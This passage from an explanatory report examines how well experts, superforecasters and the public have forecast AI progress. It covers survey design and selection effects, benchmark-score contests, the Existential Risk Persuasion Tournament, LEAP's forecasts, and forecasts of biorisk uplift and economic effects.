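Probably few panelists did this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not repeat at the end what panelists were supposed to estimate. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. If others gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, the original report may have been closer to their views than the exact wording suggests. Since nobody knows how many did so, the 23% can't be converted into a probability with any confidence.

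The institute's researchers defended the question by arguing that they could count the panelists' votes, and so score forecasts and reward accuracy, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that the question helps separate a person's own views from the panel's. Someone who would call any amount of progress "rapid" could still accurately predict the other panelists' answers. Karger added that this error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which was supported by several pieces of evidence.

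These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't justify reporting the answer as a probability. The institute accepted this point and, by December 2, 2025, had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. titotal recommends also asking for the probability directly, alongside questions that can be scored. This would show how much of a forecast reflects beliefs about AI rather than beliefs about the panel.

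Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario includes AI that can handle about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. When Bouchard wrote, the median forecast on Metaculus for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no separate option, and the list may have led them to treat that scenario as the minimum.

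One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" includes futures with even less progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The reply shows how widely people disagreed about existing AI, but the choice of scenarios could still have affected their answers. Researchers could test this directly by giving a random half of the panel an additional scenario with almost no progress and comparing the two halves' answers.

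### Percentages, odds and reference figures

The largest effect of question format appeared in a study published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023. When college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues report a similar difference, of nearly six orders of magnitude, in estimates of existential risk from AI.

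The second format added examples and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. It also can't show which answer was more reasonable. People who think in whole percentages may choose 5% to mean "unlikely", even if the figure they would defend is much smaller. But an example such as lightning may pull their answers down toward the odds of an ordinary accident, which are a poor guide to an unprecedented technology.

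AI researchers might also overstate tiny risks, but in AI Impacts' *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, Grace argues that this probably does not explain their 5% median. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave answers above 10%, which are hard to interpret as attempts to express a tiny risk. Those who had thought most about the subject, and so had more chances to compare it with other unlikely events, gave similar or slightly higher estimates. This evidence makes an error of six orders of magnitude unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

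Reference figures may also affect more ordinary forecasts. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI assisted with 2% of US work hours. The median expert predicted 18% by 2030, a ninefold increase. A later version of the source raised the estimate for November 2024 to about 4.1%, so the same forecast now implies only a little over fourfold growth. Experts who reason from growth rates would probably have given a higher forecast if they had seen the newer figure.

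### Do worried researchers answer more often?

Critics also question who takes part. If researchers who worry about AI are more willing to answer a survey about it, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the AI Impacts survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Open Philanthropy helped fund both that survey and LEAP.

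A fairly small difference in willingness to respond could change the survey's best-known result. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. The odds that a respondent held this view were therefore 57.8 to 42.2, or 1.37. If researchers who held it were twice as likely to respond as others, the odds among all researchers would be half that. Their true share would be 41%, and the median estimate would be below 5%. The median would fall below 5% if they were more than 1.37 times as likely to respond.

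AI Impacts has checked in several ways whether sceptical researchers avoided its survey. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction did not come up until the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so sceptical researchers evidently did not leave in large numbers once they saw what the survey was about.

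Respondents reported how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, and 10.3% called it a particular interest. Those who had thought about it only "a little" or "very little" gave the same median estimate, a 5% chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power. Concern about AI is unlikely to have drawn this group to the survey, so their answers are the most persuasive evidence that the median does not depend on people already worried about AI.

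That check can't detect sceptics who refused to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined its survey why they had done so. Only 12 answered, and two of them included disapproval of the research or its likely consequences among their reasons. Twelve answers are too few to estimate how common such refusals are.

Differences in response rates between groups distort the results in different directions. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, but those who did expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher estimates of risk, so including more of them would make the results more alarming. Women also responded less often and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. The evidence makes a very large selection effect unlikely, but it is weaker against a moderate one. Correcting for a moderate effect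 might lower the median from 5% to 3%, which would not show that researchers are unconcerned.

Selection could also affect forecasts of when AI will reach human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect AI to stall may be less likely to enter the field. Raising the response rate would not correct this, because those people would not be sent the survey.

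### The views of company staff

Staff at AI companies may expect rapid progress because they have access to unreleased models, because they have a financial stake, or because people who already expected it were more likely to take the job. A survey can measure how much their forecasts differ from other people's more easily than it can separate these causes.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Among the staff, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think that by then AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do in their jobs.

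Part of that difference may come from experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff and 26% of US adults report that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Staff may have better tools, more practice or jobs that suit AI better, so they could be right about their own work and still expect too much progress in other people's.

Comparing company staff with academics removes some of these differences, since both groups know the technology. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company staff that AI would soon drive explosive growth, but 25 people are too few to measure the size of that difference.

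LEAP seems to contradict this result. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so staff at the leading laboratories could forecast much faster progress without changing the group's median much.

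## Accuracy of forecasts of AI capabilities

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A forecast of a benchmark score can be checked within a year or two, unlike many forecasts about AI. Since 2021, several contests and panels have asked people to predict the best score any model would reach by a given date. Most groups underestimated progress. Superforecasters usually predicted less progress than AI experts did, though this had begun to change by spring 2026.

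### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks on June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

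| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Understanding short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

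When the contest opened, the best MATH score was 6.9%, and the contestants did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress. For both MATH and MMLU, the actual scores fell in the far tails of the contestants' probability distributions.

The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of timing. Minerva, the language model that scored 50.3%, came out on June 30, the last day that counted. If it had come out a day later, the official score would have stayed at about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

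Steinhardt considered whether the contestants were bad at the task. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could give, which may have made some of them look overconfident. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score using software without that limit. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Steinhardt concluded that the progress really was surprising. He thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, though he had only informal evidence for this. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

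A year later, Steinhardt had a better opinion of experts. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scores the forecasts that he and the Metaculus community made in July 2022 for June 2023. The best MATH score rose to 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The Metaculus forecasts were about as accurate as his. Hypermind's MMLU forecast was again much too low. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts in a large 2022 tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last.

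That ranking covers only two benchmarks. The tournament had asked about 2024, so Steinhardt had to judge its forecasts by Metaculus' newer predictions instead of actual results. He suggests that experts looked better the second time because he judged them by formal forecasts with some money at stake, rather than by remarks in hallways as he had in the first year.

Anyone could sign up to forecast on Hypermind, so the contestants' errors are evidence about a paid online crowd, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and Steinhardt's ranking both describe them as superforecasters. The tournament is a better test of superforecasters.

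### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reverses these numbers, but also lists 88 superforecasters answering a single question, which is more than the 80 that account says took part. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers to humanity. The questions ranged from benchmark scores in 2024 to human extinction by 2100. The organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-run questions could show whose long-run forecasts to trust.

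Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. Members of the merged groups debated the questions and could change their forecasts again. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' arguments.

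For questions about 2024 and 2030, the organisers promised prizes for accuracy once the answers were known. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which Hadshar also describes. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others' forecasts most closely scored best. The organisers also offered prizes for persuasive written arguments.

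Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. The format may have contributed. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalls a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, in which feedback often took more than a week. Another comment gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

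By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four about what AI could do. The table shows the probability that each group gave to the outcome that occurred, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the best high-school mathematicians.

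| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they still thought each outcome unlikely.

Even so, the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Most of the questions were not about AI. Superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about climate technology. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but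 it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat a no-change forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The institute points out that the questions favored these simple rules, since many concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that continued on their earlier trends.

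### What four AI outcomes can prove

The Olympiad question shows how much the choice of scoring rule affects the gap between the groups.

| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | AI experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 |
| Log score | −ln 0.023 = 3.77 | −ln 0.086 = 2.45 |

The experts' Brier score is about an eighth lower than the superforecasters', while their log score is about a third lower. The gap is smaller in the Brier score because that score depends on each forecast's distance from 100%, and both forecasts were far below it. The difference in log scores depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the experts' probability was nearly four times as high.

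If there had been no gold medal, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better than the experts under either rule. Their Brier score would have been 0.001, compared with 0.007 for the experts. If such events happen more than about 5% of the time, a forecaster who gives them a probability of 8.6% will do better on average under both rules than one who gives 2.3%.

The gold medal also depended on which problems the Olympiad's organisers chose. The research group Epoch AI points out in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If one more problem had been as hard as the sixth, both models would probably have missed gold.

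Multiplying the probabilities that each group assigned to the four outcomes gives a product about 65 times as large for the experts as for the superforecasters. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1.

Language models produced all four results, so the results were not independent. Someone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong every time. If the four outcomes amounted to a single surprise, the evidence would be about as strong as that from one typical question, or roughly 3 to 1. If the outcomes instead have a correlation of 0.5, an intermediate assumption, the formula for correlated errors implies that they carry as much information as 1.6 independent outcomes, which gives odds of about 5 to 1. Those odds favour the experts, but they are much weaker evidence than four independent wins would be.

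The number of AI experts was also small. Hadshar counts between five and nine AI experts and about 30 superforecasters on the tournament's questions about when advanced AI will arrive. One or two experts with unusual views could noticeably change the experts' median.

More forecasts can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the AI experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Both groups also forecast when a single system will pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

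### LEAP's forecasts and the results

The institute's later project, the expert panel LEAP, has far more AI specialists. Several of its forecasts have already proved too low. In October 2026, Todd, an AI writer and panel member, collected some of the largest misses in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd argues that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with what has happened so far.

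| Measure | Median expert's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | at least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| AI solves, or is essential to solving, a Millennium Prize problem | 20% chance by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI solved one in September 2026; official recognition is still to come |

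FrontierMath contains mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Murphy and colleagues report that the best score was 19% at the time of the survey. The median expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had a median forecast of 90% or more. Models passed 90% more than four years before the end of 2030.

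Todd writes that he predicted 32% for the end of 2026, but the panel's question asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030. If his 32% was for the end of 2025, when the actual score was about 40%, he missed by about eight points rather than about 60. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the benchmark's revised main set has 295 problems, so scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable.

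LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the panel made its forecasts in late 2025. The median expert had expected that level at the end of 2030. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. A reader's comment on the institute's article points out that 33% means five problems out of 15. On a set of that size, 53% would be eight problems, three more. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecasts were too low on either figure, but the set has so few problems that a modest improvement can match five years of expected progress.

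**Task length** is measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates how long software tasks would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. In the institute's survey of April and May 2026, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year and thought in October that this was on track.

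People who work with these measurements have also underestimated AI capabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster with colleagues at METR reconsiders a prediction made in January 2026. METR's tests then included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and by February the model Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. By early March, the forecaster thought the prediction was clearly too low.

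The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. Todd reports that when AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024, their median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and a computer has checked the proof. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would do this by December 2027.

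LEAP's experts and superforecasters were closer than the researchers, but their forecasts were almost the same as each other's. The median chance of a solution to a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The superforecaster in the title, Dan Mayland, gave 40% for 2030 but only 2% for 2027 because of the question's rules. It resolves "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, accepts the solution, and that requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

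The Clay Institute can't accept the Navier–Stokes proof until the two-year wait is over, so the 2027 question will resolve "no". Mayland's 2% will get an excellent score even though AI solved the problem before the deadline. The 2030 question could resolve either way. The Clay Institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, and the same delay would mean recognising this one in 2033. The experts' 20% would then get a Brier score of 0.04, compared with 0.64 if recognition comes in time. Neither score would be strong evidence of how well the experts understood AI's progress in mathematics.

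### Are the misses typical?

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes forecasters look too cautious. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong years early, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until its date arrives. A list of LEAP's 2030 forecasts that have already been proved wrong will therefore contain only underestimates. Todd's examples matter because the errors are so large, but counting them can't show how common underestimates are.

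A fairer test uses forecasts with the same deadline. Before 2025, the organisation AI Digest asked people to forecast five benchmark scores for the end of that year. It recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
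|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The forecasters correctly predicted a huge rise in FrontierMath scores, but some of them had extra information. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% while the survey was open, and the organisers later updated the reference scores they showed people.

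This crowd differed greatly from the public. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 were as accurate as those who expected it sooner, and perhaps slightly more so. The crowd's accuracy may therefore have come more from following AI closely than from a general expectation of fast progress that happened to suit 2025.

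Forecasters have also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Its forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, were about right, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

### Superforecasters revise their forecasts

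LEAP's early results fit Todd's claim that superforecasters were more cautious than experts. In the first three surveys, the two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts with a clear link to AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%.

By the eighth survey, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts on some questions. They expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while the experts expected this in 2030. They also expected the panel to recognise AGI slightly sooner, and their forecast of task length for the end of 2026 was slightly higher.

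The same survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. The question uses a scale on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 includes agriculture, and level 10 the rise of humans. The table gives the average level expected by people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
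|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, though they still expected a slightly smaller impact. The public hardly changed its forecasts. Todd's order therefore describes the 2022 tournament and most of LEAP's early forecasts better than it describes the groups' views in 2026. Most of the superforecasters' newer forecasts have not resolved, so it is not yet clear whether they are more accurate.

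The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

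The headline date of 2050 assumes that the panel agrees by 2100. With an 80% chance of that, a 50% conditional chance by 2050 becomes 40% overall. The median expert gave 2065 as the date with a 75% conditional chance, which becomes 60% overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% between those dates, probably in the late 2050s. The experts were also predicting when the panel would agree, so some of the delay could reflect doubts about how quickly it would do so.

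### Why forecasters expected too little

Forecasters often start from how frequently similar events have happened, which worked well in geopolitical tournaments but can mislead them about AI if they choose the wrong comparison. Mayland began with the fact that the Millennium problems had been open for about a century on average and that mathematicians had solved one of the seven. That record reflects how hard the problems are for people. He knew it could mislead him and gave some weight to a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one, which partly explains why his forecast was twice the panel's median.

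In the 2022 tournament, Hadshar found a similar division within teams. Some members extrapolated recent trends in AI. Others took what one team called "the long view", noting that people had made optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years and had often been wrong. Failed predictions from the 1960s justified some caution, but they contained little information about models that were improving every few months.

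A different reference class would have helped. A reader of Steinhardt's first report suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks rose after their introduction. On Lambada, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. This is weak evidence because it is only one case, and someone who already knows the answer can easily find a good match. But it shows that forecasters could have used past frequencies and still expected faster progress.

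Another explanation is that benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near 100%. The log-odds of the score may rise by a similar amount each month even though the score itself does not. Todd admits he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step in log-odds as one from 10% to 20%, so he expected much too small a rise from 10%.

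The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 1.03% in June 2024 to 29% in August 2025. The table shows two extrapolations of that trend.

| Method | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number of points each month | 37% | 55% |
| Add the same amount to the log-odds each month | 54% | 93% |
| Actual score | about 40% | 94% |

The straight line was closer for the first four months, and the S-shaped curve was far closer after that. Two past scores are little data for either method, and nobody could have known in 2025 that the curve would fit so well.

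Straight-line thinking can't be the whole explanation, because the experts expected less than a straight line would have given. At two points a month, the score would have passed 75% in 2027. The median expert didn't expect that until the end of 2030, so many must have expected progress to slow down. Their written reasons support this. Some experts with low forecasts accepted that scores follow an S-shaped curve but thought the fastest part was already over. Others used the same curve to argue that gains would speed up as scores approached 50%, so knowing its shape didn't help much without agreement on how far along it scores were.

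Todd made a related mistake in early 2025, when progress had recently sped up. He could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old rate and the new one. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but when many forecasters do it at the same time and the faster trend continues, they share a bias toward underestimating progress.

Forecasters may also be slow to use information that is already public. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the top MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. They raised their forecasts in later rounds. Steinhardt notes that some may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better only because they had heard about Minerva. Hypermind's contestants had less excuse for their summer 2022 median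 forecast of 72.5% on MMLU for June 2023, since Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing techniques should already give 74.2%.

Slow updating explains LEAP's errors less well than it explains errors like these. GPT-5.2's programming score came out after the panel had answered, and METR published its result for Mythos in the last days of the survey. Those forecasters were wrong about what would happen next, and checking the news more often would not have helped most of them. The superforecasters' large revisions between 2025 and 2026 also suggest that they respond to surprises, at least over several months.

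These explanations lead to different predictions. If slow updating is the main problem, forecasts should improve when organisers show everyone the latest scores. If forecasters instead expect progress to slow sooner than it does, they will keep underestimating it until it slows, and will then look accurate even though they have learned nothing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Organisers could test these explanations in such tournaments by varying what forecasters see before they answer.

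## Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy and biology

Most groups underestimated how well AI models would do on benchmarks, but some of their forecasts of AI's effects were too high and others too low. Biologists and generalists predicted that a model would match virologists on a test years later than one did, while a similar mix of people greatly overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. The online crowd that came close on several of 2025's benchmark scores predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue.

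### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance, or 1.5% if AI could already match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The generalists' answers were similar.

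The two percentages are consistent only if the experts doubted that AI would reach that level soon. If p is the chance that it would, the overall risk must be at least p × 1.5%, so a risk of 0.3% implies that p is no more than 20%. (This is approximate, because both figures are medians.)

Most participants did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts' and generalists' forecasts were at least five years too late, a larger error than most on the mathematics and programming benchmarks.

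Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that their risk estimate should have risen from 0.3% to 1.5% once o3 passed the test. But when the institute surveyed a different group of experts and superforecasters later in 2025, their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two groups may have held different views. The first group may also have treated early success on the test as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general, and given the 1.5% estimate partly for that reason.

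The experts thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI had made many non-experts much more capable, their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

A model can do well on a written test without being much help in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that measured this help among 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, 76 of them could use the internet but not language models, and 77 could use both. The main measure was the share of each group that completed three core tasks.

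In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
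| Both expert groups together | 20% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The superforecasters missed by about 2 percentage points for the internet group and 11 for the group with language models. The virologists missed by 23 and 35 points, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between the superforecasters' and the virologists'. Of the 77 participants with language models, the superforecasters expected about 12 to succeed and the virologists expected about 31, but only four did.

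The superforecasters' lead over the experts is uncertain. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the samples.

The virologists' largest mistake was expecting 30% of beginners to succeed without a language model, more than four times the actual share. Their median forecasts imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that models would double it. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five of the trial's tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' ratio was closer to this estimate, but the range also includes the superforecasters' doubling.

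Virologists may find it hard to imagine doing this work without training, so someone who teaches beginners in a laboratory might have been a better expert to ask. The superforecasters may have done well because they knew that people often fail at long, unfamiliar tasks, and knowing that requires no knowledge of viruses.

The participants also misjudged the models. Over the eight weeks, those without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those with the models came to see them as less helpful. The second group did benefit somewhat, since it generally progressed further through the intermediate steps.

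### How the trial changed estimates of risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately (ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists), the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

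These changes are small compared with the errors in the forecasts of the trial, which makes sense if laboratory skill is only one of several things an outbreak depends on. When the forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with language models succeeded and 5% of the others did, their median risk estimate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

The forecasters expected real repeats of the study to show slow progress, with 7% of the language-model group succeeding in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%, although chance would typically shift the result by about three points in a group of 77 people. The forecasters had seen the earlier result and one another's earlier answers, so their close agreement may reflect those shared figures more than separate judgements about newer models. If they have overcorrected for one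 surprise, they could now underestimate progress in laboratory skills, as other groups did with benchmarks.

Another forecast seems to point the opposite way. AI Digest's survey of online forecasters also asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger rating for its models from "medium" to "high" during 2025 in an area that includes biology. The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch AI attributes the miss mainly to forecasters underestimating how much models could help non-experts, and thinks GPT-5.2 provides such help. The trial used models from several months earlier, so its result and Epoch AI's view could both be right. The rating is also a company's judgement about what a model might enable, while the trial measured what people managed to do.

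### Growth and employment

The effects of AI on a whole economy take longer to observe. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 2030 and 2050 from 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and participants took eight hours on average to complete it.

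Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the study. The economists who did were younger and less often cited than those invited, and only two came from the study's list of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues gave some economists' answers more weight to correct for differences in experience and location, but this barely changed the results. The weighting can't correct for differences in interest in AI.

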